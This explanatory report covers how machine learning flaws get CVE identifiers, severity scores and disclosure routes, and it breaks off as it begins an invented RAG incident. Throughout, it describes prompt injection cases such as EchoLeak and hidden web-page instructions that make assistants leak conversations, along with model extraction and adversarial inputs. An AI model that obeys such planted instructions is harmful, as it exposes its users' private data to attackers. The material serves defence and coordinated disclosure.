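| Where can the attacker be? | Anywhere on the network (0.85) | Anywhere on the network (0.85) |
| How complex is the attack? | Low (0.77) | Low (0.77) |
| What privileges does it need? | None (0.85) | None (0.85) |
| Must a user do something? | No (0.85) | No (0.85) |
| Does the damage spread beyond the vulnerable part? (scope) | Yes, "changed" | No, "unchanged" |
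| Loss of confidentiality | None (0) | None (0) |
| Loss of integrity | High (0.56) | Low (0.22) |
| Loss of availability | High (0.56) | None (0) |

The first four answers give the same exploitability in both cases:

8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89

For the worst case, the three losses combine to 1 − (1 − 0) × (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.56) = 0.8064. Because fooling the classifier also changes what the car does, the formula for changed scope applies:

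impact = 7.52 × (0.8064 − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.8064 − 0.02)¹⁵ = 5.76

score = 1.08 × (5.76 + 3.89) = 10.42, which CVSS caps at 10.0

For the photo sorter, the impact is 6.42 × 0.22 = 1.41, and the score is 1.41 + 3.89 = 5.3. The attack is equally easy in both cases and exploits the same weakness in the same algorithm. One score is the maximum and the other is "medium" only because the scorer assumes a different use for the classifier in each case.

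Spring and colleagues doubted that a score of 10.0 was reasonable and suspected that CVSS was at fault. People had already complained that it works poorly for medical devices, robots and industrial control systems. Version 4.0, which FIRST released in 2023, replaces the scope question with separate ratings for the vulnerable system and for other systems, but the scorer still has to imagine where the algorithm is running.

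### An identifier for a trained model

A trained model looks more like a product than an algorithm does, because it has a version and may stay in use for years. For the second half of the thought experiment, Spring and colleagues used a T-shirt whose printed pattern stops object detectors from detecting the person wearing it. Its designers had fooled two popular detectors, Faster R-CNN and YOLOv2, both trained on COCO, a public image collection. Spring and colleagues named the imaginary entry "CVE-tee".

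A machine learning flaw may already have received a catalogue number. CVE-2019-8760 concerns Face ID, the face recognition that unlocks Apple's phones, and Apple fixed it by "improving Face ID machine learning models". Apple gave no details, so Spring and colleagues couldn't use the case to test each service.

As far as anyone knew in 2020, an attacker who understood any model's defences could get past them. Every published model would therefore have at least one open CVE entry at the discovery stage. Spring and colleagues saw some merit in this, because it would warn developers to think carefully before relying on such models for security.

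Response teams would have more reports to take in, because one algorithm can produce many models. The makers of Faster R-CNN released it first for MATLAB and then for Python, and other programmers rebuilt it with several other tools. Somebody would have to decide which versions were similar enough to share an identifier, and then keep track of everything derived from them. Spring and colleagues expected at most several hundred extra entries a year, when the CVE programme was already assigning about 20,000. They also expected most of the new entries to have severity scores above 9.0, so many would already be marked "critical" when they reached the teams.

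One doubtful answer can change such a score. The T-shirt's wearer must stand in front of the camera, so a scorer might rate the attack vector "physical" (0.2) instead of "network" (0.85). With the other worst-case answers unchanged, the score drops from 10.0 to 7.3. But CVSS reserves "physical" for attackers who touch or handle the vulnerable device, which the wearer doesn't do.

Analysis is easier when the model and the attack are specific. A site that uses a detector to spot intruders could require staff to wear a uniform and have guards enforce the rule. It could also switch to infrared cameras and a model trained on infrared images, since a heat pattern is harder to make than a printed shirt. An advisory for CVE-tee could then recommend these measures, whereas an advisory for gradient descent could offer only general advice about sensors, filters and monitoring.

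Coordination might get worse before it got better. Researchers who saw an identifier as a black mark against their work might stop sharing their models, especially when nobody could tell them which line of code to change. There would still be no list of the products that contain a given model. Spring and colleagues were somewhat encouraged by medical devices, where response teams and manufacturers gradually learned to work together with help from regulation and an industry group. They also mentioned OpenAI's staged release of its language model GPT-2 over six months, which was at least an attempt at coordinated disclosure. Conflict over disclosure would remain, because academic researchers are under pressure to publish quickly whether they attack an algorithm or a model.

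Assigning identifiers to models rather than algorithms therefore gives operators more practical help, but it requires maintaining far more entries.

### Priorities that depend on the user

Spring and colleagues preferred to set priorities with Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), which some of them had helped to develop. SSVC is a decision tree that ends in an action instead of a number. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) uses a version in which the action depends on whether anyone has exploited the vulnerability, whether an attacker can automate the attack, how much control the vulnerability gives the attacker, and how badly it would affect the organisation's work and the public's well-being. The actions range from "track", which means monitoring the vulnerability, to "act".

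With SSVC, the owner of the photo sorter and the operator of a fleet of cars can reach different decisions about the same flaw without either being wrong. This makes the method suitable for machine learning, but it is also harder to use, because the user must know what the model does and who can access it. A decision to "act" also doesn't help much when no repair exists.

SSVC is becoming easier to use because CISA has published its answers to some of SSVC's questions since 2024. The US National Vulnerability Database was to include those answers from 17 June 2026, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *NIST National Vulnerability Database (NVD) Expands to Include SSVC and "Affected" Information* (2026).

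In 2025 OWASP drafted an AI Vulnerability Scoring System, which adapts CVSS for agents. It averages a CVSS score with a second score for ten traits that could make an attack worse, such as how freely the agent acts and which tools it controls, then adjusts the result for how far attackers have developed an exploit. The second score covers a danger that CVSS leaves out, but it is of little use for a road-sign classifier, which isn't an agent. A classifier with a CVSS score of 10.0 and none of the ten traits would get 5.0, however many cars relied on it.

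### Which flaws have received identifiers

Some machine learning flaws had CVE identifiers or CERT/CC notes before the thought experiment. CVE-2019-20634 concerns a Proofpoint email filter that wrote its scores into the headers of the messages it checked. Researchers collected the scores, used them to train a copy of the filter's classifier, and studied the copy to learn how to write emails that the original would let through. The attack was model extraction followed by adversarial inputs, but Proofpoint had made it possible by showing the scores to outsiders.

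Also in 2019, researchers at Skylight Cyber found that they could get malicious files past Cylance's antivirus program, which relied on machine learning, by appending text from a harmless computer game. CERT/CC published note VU#489481 about the flaw. Because Cylance owned the product, it could send out an update, which nobody could do for gradient descent. It changed both the model and the code that prepared files for it.

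Later cases mostly involve language models inside larger applications. CVE-2023-29374 is a vulnerability in LangChain, a library for building such applications. Up to version 0.0.131, its component for solving mathematical problems asked a language model to write Python code and then ran that code, so a hostile prompt could make it run almost any code. The developers addressed this in ordinary code by restricting the component to evaluating mathematical expressions.

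The software company GitLab has an entry for a prompt injection that let an attacker extract the contents of a private discussion. CIRCL, Luxembourg's response team for private organisations, reproduces the record. Like an entry for any other bug, it lists the affected versions, the repaired versions and a CVSS score, in this case 6.4. The scorer knew what the product did and what an attacker could get from it, and so didn't have to imagine a hypothetical harm such as a car crash.

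EchoLeak, or CVE-2025-32711, was a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's emails and documents. An attacker could email someone hidden instructions. When the recipient later asked Copilot a question, it might retrieve the email, follow the instructions and send internal information to the attacker, even if the recipient had never clicked on anything. Microsoft gave the flaw a severity score of 9.3 and fixed it on its own servers. Customers had nothing to install, so the identifier was mainly useful for informing them that they had been exposed.

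Each of these products had an owner, and in the later cases the owner could change the software around the language model. None of the repairs made the model itself immune to prompt injection.

Entries for machine learning flaws are still a very small part of the catalogue. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, used AI agents to sort about 128,000 entries from 2021 to 2025. About 1.57 per cent concerned AI, and two thirds of those described traditional flaws. That leaves roughly 650 entries in five years for attacks on machine learning itself, assuming the agents sorted them correctly.

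### Current guidance

The CVE programme has moved towards numbering flaws in applications rather than in most models. It formed a working group on AI in August 2024. An early conclusion, according to the security company Zafran's *No CVE No Problem*, was that bypassing a prompt injection detector differs from a prompt injection that merits an identifier. In January 2025 the CVE Board (2025), which oversees the programme, heard that the group was still drafting a position. By October the group had a draft playbook for organisations that release AI products, covering prompt injection and bugs in how programs load model files. The CVE Board minutes record the group's view that most problems arise in applications, not models. Board members wanted more precise guidance on how a vulnerability differs from a weakness or an exploit. CERT/CC's analysts had disagreed with the rules on the same point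 five years earlier.

The chipmaker NVIDIA makes the fullest case against giving models vulnerability identifiers. It argues that a vulnerability must be a weakness in a product that breaks a guarantee of confidentiality, integrity or availability. Most attacks on a model only exploit the way it normally produces answers, so the identifier should go to the vulnerability in the framework or application that uses the model. NVIDIA allows one possible exception, a model with a deliberately planted backdoor, because the tampered weights are a specific object that people can trace and delete.

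This amounts to treating a language model like arithmetic with decimal fractions under rule 7.2.5. The model is known to make mistakes, and each application that fails to guard against them gets its own identifier. The argument is convincing for an assistant whose developer can restrict its tools or check its output, but it works less well for a classifier whose answer is the whole product. Separate entries can also hide a common cause, such as when one attack succeeds against 50 applications because they share a model.

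CWE could record the common cause, and it now has an entry for prompt injection, CWE-1427. CIRCL's *CWE 1427* reproduces the entry, which classes prompt injection as a kind of command injection and describes the developer's error as failing to neutralise input before it enters the prompt. That comparison may lead developers to expect too much from filtering, since a language model has no equivalent of the parameterised queries that protect a database. According to the notes CIRCL reproduces, indirect prompt injection and jailbreaking may need a different CWE entry. For indirect injection, the root cause may be that the developer trusted a third party's text at all.

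A separate AI working group contributes to CWE. Cisco, which has a representative among the group's leaders, reports that several old entries, including those for SQL injection and code injection, now include examples from AI products. These examples should help analysts recognise familiar mistakes in products that are new to them.

### A catalogue under strain

A CVE identifier is most useful when somebody adds the details that scanners and administrators need, such as a severity score and the exact names of the affected products. For years NIST tried to add these details to every entry in the National Vulnerability Database, a task it calls enrichment. Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog* (2026) reports that submissions rose by 263 per cent between 2020 and 2025. NIST enriched nearly 42,000 entries in 2025, 45 per cent more than in any previous year, but still fell behind.

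On 15 April 2026 NIST stopped trying to enrich every catalogued vulnerability. It now prioritises those that attackers are known to have exploited, those in software that the federal government uses and those in certain critical software, according to *NIST Wants to Modernize the NVD* (2026), a post on a vulnerability disclosure blog. A flaw in a freely available model would often fall outside all three groups. Scanners that rely on NIST's data could then miss it, even if it had an identifier.

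In April 2025, CISA extended the contract that funds the CVE programme only hours before it would have lapsed. ITIF's *Modernizing the National Vulnerability Database for Growing Cyber Risks* (2026) describes how, in May 2026, the Commerce Department's Inspector General found serious failures in how NIST ran and governed the National Vulnerability Database.

AI tools that search for bugs have added to the load. More than 700 people from 70 countries registered for an online forum on the subject in July 2026. Some participants said they were receiving at least ten times as many reports as before, and many complained of duplicates and false alarms. According to notes published by the CVE Program (2026), AI models tend to exaggerate severity when someone asks them for a number, but may do better when they answer each CVSS question against set criteria. The participants wanted better product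 names and identifiers, but did not agree on how far to change the programme.

A CVE entry can have the maximum severity score even if the vulnerability doesn't exist. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws* that the security company JFrog examined 55 CVE entries from a single online code repository and found that AI had invented 54 of the vulnerabilities. The invented ones had still reached the US government's database, one of them with a severity score of 10.

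CISA wants AI companies to assign more CVE identifiers themselves. The number of Numbering Authorities grew from about 120 in 2020 to 502 by the end of March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA*. A six-month trial would let leading AI companies number the flaws that their models find in other people's software. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* sets conditions that include human checks and reproducible evidence. A company also must not assign an identifier if an attacker could reach the flaw only in an unsupported or unrealistic set-up. That condition would also answer one of the objections to numbering VU#425163, that many classifiers never receive hostile input, although the trial doesn't cover weaknesses in the AI companies' own models.

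On 12 August 2026, NIST asked the public how to modernise the National Vulnerability Database "in the Age of Artificial Intelligence", with replies due by 13 October. Most of the consultation is about using AI to find, rank and repair vulnerabilities in ordinary software. The question most relevant to models is whether identifiers, product names and severity scores are still adequate, according to ANSI's *Modernizing the National Vulnerability Database for the AI Era* (2026).

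Product names may be the most difficult of these for models. A developer can download a model, train it a little further and publish the result under a new name, and an administrator who sees an entry for the original needs to know whether it also applies to the copy. A company that hosts a model can also change it without giving customers a new version number. NIST is revising Common Platform Enumeration, the naming scheme that the database uses, but its stated aims in *Shaping the NVD for the Future* are to describe hardware better and to apply the lessons of more than a decade of use, with no mention of models.

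NIST is also building an AI tool, V-etalon, to help with enrichment. *NIST Wants to Modernize the NVD* warns that such automation could expose the database to prompt injection, because outsiders can influence the wording of CVE descriptions. An attacker might hide an instruction in a description so that the model assigns a low score or names the wrong product. The post recommends that NIST publish its error rates, label AI-generated details and have a person review anything that organisations use to prove that they comply with security rules.

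## Where can someone who finds a flaw in a model report it?

A flaw can't get an identifier or a mitigation until its finder reports it. Suppose a researcher hides a line of text in a web page, and assistants from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all follow it and send the user's conversation to a stranger. A shopping assistant sold by a small company does the same because it is built on one of those three companies' models. The researcher has tried the line only on their own accounts and doesn't know of anyone using it in an attack.

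A bug in a web server usually has one maker to contact, but this invented prompt injection has at least four, and it may work on products the finder has never heard of. For *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 reporting systems, consulted 49 experts at 32 organisations, and concluded that even experienced AI researchers have trouble working out where to send a report. All the channels described here are voluntary, though some companies also have legal duties to report incidents.

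### Reporting to each developer

Anthropic takes vulnerability reports through HackerOne and OpenAI through Bugcrowd, two platforms that run reporting programmes for other companies. Bugcrowd helps sort the reports about OpenAI's products, so the first person to read one may not work for OpenAI. Google has its own form. Some companies pay for valid reports through bug bounties. Others offer recognition and some protection from prosecution, but no money.

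Small companies may have no reporting channel. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, looked for the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products and found no way to report a vulnerability to 96 of them (36 per cent). Only 48 companies mentioned AI vulnerabilities in their policies. Forty-six companies, mostly model developers, explained which AI reports they wanted. Another 115, typically makers of generative AI applications, did not mention AI reports, and the remaining 103 either rejected them or had no channel. Companies that want to start a disclosure programme can follow general guidance from CISA, the US National Security Agency and their Japanese and Dutch counterparts. It covers how to set the scope, sort reports and assign CVE identifiers, according to CPO Magazine's *CISA and NSA Release "Best Practices" Guidance for Coordinated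 Vulnerability Disclosure Programs*.

Whether a company accepts the report may depend on how the finder describes the flaw. Piao and colleagues found that vulnerabilities defined by their effect on security, such as exposing private data, were in scope 91 per cent of the time. The figure was 71 per cent for prompt injection, 45 per cent for harmful output, 27 per cent for jailbreaking and 17 per cent for invented facts. Few companies mention AI vulnerabilities, so these percentages describe a small group. Still, the finder would do well to say first that a stranger can read private conversations, and then explain the prompt injection. If the hidden line only made the assistants insult people, the same companies would be less likely to accept the report.

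Programmes differ in which flaws they accept. Google defines four kinds of prompt attack but accepts only three in its vulnerability programme, and sends reports about offensive content elsewhere. According to *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024), Microsoft's programme excluded prompt injection unless it reached privileged information belonging to other users. The finder's attack would probably qualify under Microsoft's rule, but they would have to read each company's policy to know.

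Short forms save the finder time but can omit information the developer needs. OpenAI's form on Bugcrowd has seven fields. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that to fix a flaw they need to know the model's version and how the finder accessed the model, for example through a website, a programming interface or another company's product. Most forms have a field for the model's name but no standard fields for its version or how the finder accessed it.

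The finder may get little response. Piao and colleagues describe a research team that found an attack on several companies' language systems, using a change in the text's encoding that a reader can't see. The team told the companies but heard little back, and most did not fix the flaw at the time. Longpre and colleagues also found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw. Our finder would therefore have to fill in three companies' forms and find a contact at the fourth.

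### Reporting to CERT/CC

The finder can instead send one report to CERT/CC, which accepts vulnerability reports, including anonymous ones, about any maker's products. Its form is longer, with up to 29 fields, 13 of them required.

Reports go into VINCE, the online system that CERT/CC uses to connect finders with makers. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, AI reports can arrive there through FLARE-AI, the new reporting website described below. CERT/CC's staff review these reports with AISIRT, the AI Security Incident Response Team that the Software Engineering Institute set up in 2023. If they think the flaw warrants it, they arrange disclosure with the affected developers, sellers and integrators (companies that build other people's models into their own products). They can also assign a CVE identifier and publish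 a vulnerability note. The finder gets help with the negotiations and a public record of the flaw, but no bounty.

Lauren McIlvenny, who leads AISIRT, says that people who find a problem in one system don't usually check whether other companies' products share it. They often report it to a single vendor, and she thinks many AI flaws have probably gone unreported. CERT/CC can look across companies, which a single finder can't do. But without a list of the products built on each model, it would start with the four companies in the report and might never learn that a fifth was affected.

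Software security experts know CERT/CC well, but AI researchers are less familiar with it, according to Longpre and colleagues. Its staff did publish lessons from coordinating machine learning vulnerabilities in a 2024 paper, and CISA and MITRE have also begun to handle such cases. CISA's form would not suit the finder yet, because it is for security incidents and nobody has used the attack.

### Flaw and incident databases

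Several organisations collect reports of AI flaws and incidents so that others can learn from them. The AI Incident Database (AIID) gathers reports of harmful events, mostly from the news. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) also accepts flaws that have not yet hurt anyone. MITRE's ATLAS records attacks on AI systems. Mozilla's 0DIN is closer to a bug bounty, since it takes reports about any company's AI and coordinates with the makers.

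The table gives part of Longpre and colleagues' comparison. A "hazard" is a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. The last column shows whether the organisation has a process for sharing or coordinating reports. An organisation with such a process doesn't necessarily send reports to competitors.

| Channel | Covers | Required fields | All fields | Anonymous reports | Route to publication | Sharing process |
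|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (HackerOne) | Vulnerabilities | 5 | 9–20 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Vulnerabilities | 8–9 | 10–12 | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI (Bugcrowd) | Vulnerabilities | 4 | 7 | No | Yes | Yes |
| CERT/CC | Vulnerabilities | 13 | 23–29 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| CISA | Security incidents | 18–20 | 28–45 | No | No | Yes |
| MITRE ATLAS | Incidents | 15 | 53 | No | No | Yes |
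| AVID | Vulnerabilities, hazards | 6 | 13–19 | No | Yes | No |
| 0DIN | Vulnerabilities, hazards, incidents already reported | 9 | 10 | No | Yes | Yes |
| AIID | Vulnerabilities, hazards, incidents | 7 | 19 | Yes | Yes | No |

A public database is a poor place to first report an attack that still works. Cattell and colleagues point out that AIID, AVID and ATLAS were not designed to coordinate disclosure and gave makers no way to contest an entry. Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues (2024), in *Position: Mind the Gap*, add that incident reports are mainly about harm. The OECD's reporting format has 29 fields for who was harmed and how, but none for the attacker or the weakness, so someone who receives such a report can't easily tell which companies to warn privately before the attack becomes public.

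Databases could be more useful once the companies have dealt with the attack. But to let others reproduce an incident, a company would have to share its model or data, and it may consider both trade secrets. Bieringer and colleagues suggest finding the root cause and demonstrating it on a public model with different data. For example, if a certain string makes a company's model repeat private training data, the company could show the same effect on a public model, and other developers could then check their own. This only works if the company identifies the cause correctly, which the researchers admit may be difficult or impossible.

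### Publishing without notice

The finder could also publish the attack online or in a paper. Every company would hear about it, but so would anyone who wanted to use it. People already post many jailbreaks on social media. Longpre and colleagues attribute this partly to confusing reporting channels, since a developer may have two or three addresses for different kinds of report.

Academic custom also favours publishing quickly, without warning the model's maker. Spring and Householder (2021) observed that flaws in algorithms were well known among academics, but saw no clear channel for communicating them outside academia. A researcher who publishes without notice may not know there is anyone to tell.

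Some researchers follow the software security custom of reporting a flaw privately before publishing it. Cattell and colleagues describe researchers who found a way to make ChatGPT reveal training data in 2023. The researchers told OpenAI and waited 90 days, a standard period in software security, before publishing.

Waiting to publish a flaw makes the most sense when the maker is writing a patch. If nobody knows how to remove the flaw, 90 days may pass without a fix, and users won't have known to protect themselves. Bieringer and colleagues consider it unresolved how responsible disclosure should work for such flaws. They also argue that finding another prompt injection adds little, because almost every model has weaknesses of this kind. In their view, the purpose of reporting should be to learn which weaknesses attackers exploit in practice.

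They propose "disclosure datasets". Organisations would collect harmful inputs and release them in batches, which developers would use to strengthen their next models. This would take less work than handling every prompt separately, and developers could change who has access or add other protection before a batch came out. The approach seems well suited to the thousands of minor variations on known jailbreaks, but less suited to our finder's attack. The shopping assistant's maker could stop the leak at once by blocking messages to unknown addresses, so it shouldn't have to wait for the next batch to hear about it.

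A waiting period is therefore still useful without a patch, provided the people who can install a mitigation hear about the flaw at the start. It is harder to say how long the period should last. CERT/CC's *CVD Guide* reports that the centre found no single right answer in nearly three decades of coordinating disclosure for ordinary software.

### Coordinated Flaw Disclosure

Cattell and colleagues proposed a different procedure in 2024, after concluding that the existing CVE programme was too narrow. The programme counts only problems that affect confidentiality, integrity or availability, but a hiring model that is biased against one group can harm people without affecting any of these. Cattell and colleagues therefore define a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the model's stated intent and scope. This is narrower than the everyday meaning because it depends on what the developer has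 stated.

Developers would make these statements in an extended "model card", a document that describes a model and its uses. The intent section gives the system's purpose and, where possible, measurable promises. In one example, the developer of a malware detector promises to flag no more than one harmless file in 1,000 for any customer with more than 100 devices. The scope section lists known problems that the developer can't or won't solve within about a year. For example, the developer of an image model might warn people not to use it for sensitive purposes because it is vulnerable to adversarial inputs.

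Anyone who thought that a model broke its card's promises would submit a set of inputs with the outputs that the model should not have produced. The maker would then take two steps:

1. Check whether the evidence supports the claim, and reject the report or request more data if it doesn't.
2. Decide whether the behaviour is in scope and violates the intent.

If the maker rejected a report at either step, the finder could appeal to an independent panel. The panel matters most when only the maker has the data to settle the question. For instance, a finder might show 50 biased answers, and the maker might reply that they don't represent the millions the model gives. The maker could show the panel its confidential records without publishing them, and the panel could uphold the report if the records didn't support the maker's claim.

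Statistical evidence matters much more for model flaws than for ordinary bugs. People expect a spam filter to miss some messages, so its maker learns very little from a report of one missed message, and even thousands of misses might only mean that the filter needs more training data. A simple method for getting any message past the filter, however, is worth reporting. Makers consider some other failures unacceptable even once. Leaking a private conversation is probably one of these, so the finder might need only a few examples.

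Cattell and colleagues also want software to verify the submitted examples automatically and to test later versions of the model on them, since a repaired flaw can return after retraining. This would work well for prompt injection, because the finder's web page could become a permanent test.

The main weakness of the scheme is that the maker writes the card and could use it to exclude any awkward flaw. One of the sample scope statements, for a language model with no protections, excludes prompt injection. If the model under the shopping assistant had such a card, the finder would have no case against the model's developer and would have to turn to the small company, whose own card might cover more. As a partial answer, Cattell and colleagues propose a "common use" clause. When enough people use a model for a purpose that its card doesn't mention, the maker would have to add that purpose,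 and the panel could recommend disclosure of a serious flaw in the meantime. They don't specify how many people would be enough.

The process also deals with one maker at a time, so our finder would have to submit four reports, one against each card. Other companies could still learn about the flaw from the proposed public catalogue, Common Flaws and Exposures, after a maker or the panel had accepted it.

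Organisers tried the scheme at DEF CON 32, a hackers' conference in 2024. Participants received detailed model cards and submitted statistically valid reports through a dedicated platform, and an independent panel mediated disputes. Longpre and colleagues think the event showed that outside evaluation of this kind is feasible at scale. Everyday use would be harder, since at the event everyone had a suitable card and the makers had agreed to respond. Cattell and colleagues note that model cards have no common standard, and describe the card for one Mistral model as too sparse for the process.

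### The 2025 proposals for third-party disclosure

Later in 2024, researchers, companies and officials discussed outside evaluation of AI at a workshop led by Stanford, MIT and Princeton. According to Carnegie Mellon University, participants called for standard flaw reports, disclosure programmes for AI and better infrastructure for sharing findings. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) presented the resulting paper, which had 34 authors from machine learning, law, security, social science and policy. The paper also called for legal protection for independent researchers.

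The bug bounty platforms supported the proposals. Cohen and Sherrets, in *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure*, argued that methods for managing software vulnerabilities could be adapted to security and other flaws in AI. A co-author of the paper, writing for Bugcrowd, also drew on decades of experience with software. Both companies sell reporting services and would gain from a rule that every AI developer should have a programme, but they also know how such programmes work.

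By 2026 the proposals had made uneven progress. The proposed standard report now exists as FLARE-AI, and CERT/CC has connected it to VINCE. Disclosure programmes are common among the large model developers and much rarer among the companies that build on their models. Legal protection has advanced least, and Longpre and colleagues were still asking for it in 2026.

### FLARE-AI

FLARE-AI (Flaw Reporting for AI) is a free, open-source website where someone can fill in one form to create a report for many recipients. It accepts reports of vulnerabilities, hazards, incidents and any other flaws. Its makers included an engineer at Google and staff of the AI Incident Database, the model-sharing site Hugging Face and the Software Engineering Institute.

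A reporter starts with three yes-or-no questions:

- Has the flaw already caused harm?
- Could someone with bad intent use it?
- Does it involve child sexual abuse material, real or synthetic?

If the answer to the third question is yes, the site stops the normal process and directs the reporter to specialist authorities, because even holding or sending the evidence may be a crime. Only one of the 12 systems in the survey, AIID's, had guidance on this. The other two answers determine whether the reporter fills in an incident, security incident, vulnerability or hazard report. Our finder would answer no, yes and no, so would fill in a vulnerability report.

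The finder would then name the four assistants, describe the flaw and its possible harm, and give contact details if they wished. The form has up to 30 fields, but only six are required. The optional fields include steps to reproduce the flaw, the access an attacker needs, severity for individuals and for society, and the finder's plans for publication. Publication plans help recipients decide what is urgent, but among the existing systems, only CERT/CC's and Google's forms had a field for whether the flaw was public or soon would be.

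Longpre and colleagues give an example of a completed report, which covers a model extraction attack. It describes how a researcher used two features of OpenAI's programming interface, one that revealed the probabilities of words and one that changed them, to recover the final layer of two models, ada and babbage. The report lists the severity as high and the prevalence as uncommon. It also notes that the attacker needs only the ability to send queries and that the researcher intends to publish within 30 days. A developer's security staff could begin to assess the attack from these details without first writing back to the researcher.

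After answering the site's questions, the finder can download the report and send it themselves, or choose recipients from dozens of developers, agencies and databases. Based on the answers, the site suggests the developer of any assistant the finder named, CERT/CC for a security flaw, and the incident databases for harm that has already happened. The report is machine-readable, and the site can convert it to the layouts that CERT/CC and others use. By default the site doesn't store reports, partly because a central collection of unrepaired flaws would attract attackers.

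Security researchers warned that too many compulsory fields on the form would put reporters off, while developers, who receive the reports, asked for more detail, including the reporter's country, because their legal duties vary by place. Academics pointed out that an outsider can't usually tell whether a flaw comes from the training data or from the developer's instructions. The designers made such fields optional or added "unknown" as an answer. They also dropped the term "real-world" incident after vulnerability coordinators found it ambiguous.

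For our finder, the site would replace three forms and a search for an address. It would help less with products the finder hasn't tried, because automatic routing depends on which systems the reporter names. Longpre and colleagues leave to future work the flaws that spread through modified or embedded models. The finder would still need CERT/CC to look for other affected products, which makes the connection to VINCE especially useful.

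There is no evidence yet that FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster repairs. Its designers had security researchers use early versions to report flaws they had already found, but this only tested how easy the form was to use. Most of the experts they consulted were in North America and Europe. Small developers may struggle to process machine-readable reports that a large company can feed directly into its own systems.

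### Legal risks for the finder

Someone who attacks a live service to see whether it is vulnerable may break its terms of use or the law, even with good intentions. The example report on model extraction acknowledges that the attack may have violated the terms on reverse engineering, so a finder who sends such a report gives the company written evidence of a possible violation.

Many disclosure policies therefore contain a "safe harbour", in which the company promises not to take legal action over good-faith research that follows its rules. Each promise binds only the company that makes it, so our finder would need one from each of the four companies, and would not have one from the small company if it has no policy. The finder didn't know in advance which assistants would obey the hidden line, so they may have tested some products before reading the relevant rules.

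The law offers researchers limited help. Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids people to bypass technical locks, but the US Copyright Office has granted some exemptions for studying protected systems. The OECD and the EU have promoted immunity for researchers who act within an authorised disclosure framework. Cattell and colleagues call for people who study flaws such as bias to have the same protection as security researchers. At present they can fall outside a company's safe harbour because its policy covers only security.

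Small details of a form can also affect the finder's position. FLARE-AI's designers renamed a field from "policy violations" to "potential policy violations" because the original sounded like an admission of wrongdoing. They also made contact details optional. Anonymity protects nervous reporters, but it prevents anyone from asking them questions or agreeing a publication date with them.

A researcher who finds that an image model can produce child sexual abuse material may commit an offence by keeping the proof, and no company's promise can make possessing it legal. Child safety organisations advised FLARE-AI's designers to split such reports, so that the evidence goes only to the proper authorities and others can learn which model has the flaw from a version that contains none of the material.

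### Would open channels swamp security teams?

A channel that accepts reports of every kind of flaw could make the urgent ones hard to find. Piao and colleagues compared company policies with 320 public incidents and found that most incidents concerned harmful content, whereas the companies mainly wanted reports of technical vulnerabilities. If CERT/CC accepted everything, its staff might spend much of their time on offensive or mistaken model answers, which they have no special ability to judge.

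There could be too many reports to handle, even if they all described real attacks. Bieringer and colleagues note that engineers, security staff, lawyers and press officers may all work on a single conventional vulnerability, which is practical because serious ones are fairly rare. But attacks on models can differ from one query to the next. Security researchers warned FLARE-AI's designers that people could flood the system with reports whose prompts differed by only a few words. These reports would add to the surge in ordinary bug reports that AI tools have already caused.

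Supporters of open channels reply that sorting can keep most of this away from security teams. Someone reporting a chatbot's bad medical advice on FLARE-AI would say that it had caused harm but involved no attacker, and the site would suggest an incident database. Under Coordinated Flaw Disclosure, a report that the evidence didn't support would fail at the first step. Software could do some of this checking before a person saw the report. Security researchers suggested that it could also group reports by meaning to catch reworded duplicates.

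Sorting reports this way should work well for separating bias or bad advice from attacks, but it is less convincing as a way to handle a large volume of reports. FLARE-AI relies on reporters to classify the flaws they find, and someone with bad intent could use almost any flaw, so cautious reporters may answer yes to the second question and send their reports to security staff. The site also makes it as easy to send a worthless report to a dozen organisations as to one, and each of them then has to read it. CERT/CC, by contrast, decides for itself which reports warrant coordination. A sensible arrangement would let anyone submit any report, but pass it to a response team only after someone had reproduced the flaw and found that it violated a security policy. That checking would need funding, and neither proposal includes a budget for it.

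## How does a team respond when a machine learning system is attacked?

If an attacker exploits a flaw before anyone reports it, a response team has an incident to handle as well as a vulnerability. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) is the first revision since 2012 of SP 800-61, NIST's general guide to handling incidents. The old edition described a cycle of work that a separate team could usually finish within a day or two. The new one spreads the work over six functions (govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover) because incidents are now frequent and recovery often takes weeks or months.

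The new edition also leaves out step-by-step instructions. Nelson and colleagues explain that the details change too often, and differ too much between technologies, for one document to cover them all and stay current. A team facing an attack on a language model can learn from the guide what it should achieve, but needs other sources for the specific steps.

The team can follow its usual planning cycle, according to two speakers at a NIST workshop in May 2026. In NIST's booklet for the event, *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists*, Robert Saul of Amazon Web Services describes the work as the same cycle with new assets, people and kinds of failure. Kyriakos Lambros of the security company Zenity agrees, but thinks each phase has one weak point that AI agents make worse.

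### An invented incident

The following incident is invented. A mobile phone company runs a customer-service assistant built on another company's language model. When a customer asks a question, software searches 40,000 documents for relevant passages and adds them to the prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The documents include help pages, staff notes and answers that customers have posted on the company's forum. The assistant can also look up customer accounts with a tool, and it has a memory, made up of notes it keeps about each user between chats.

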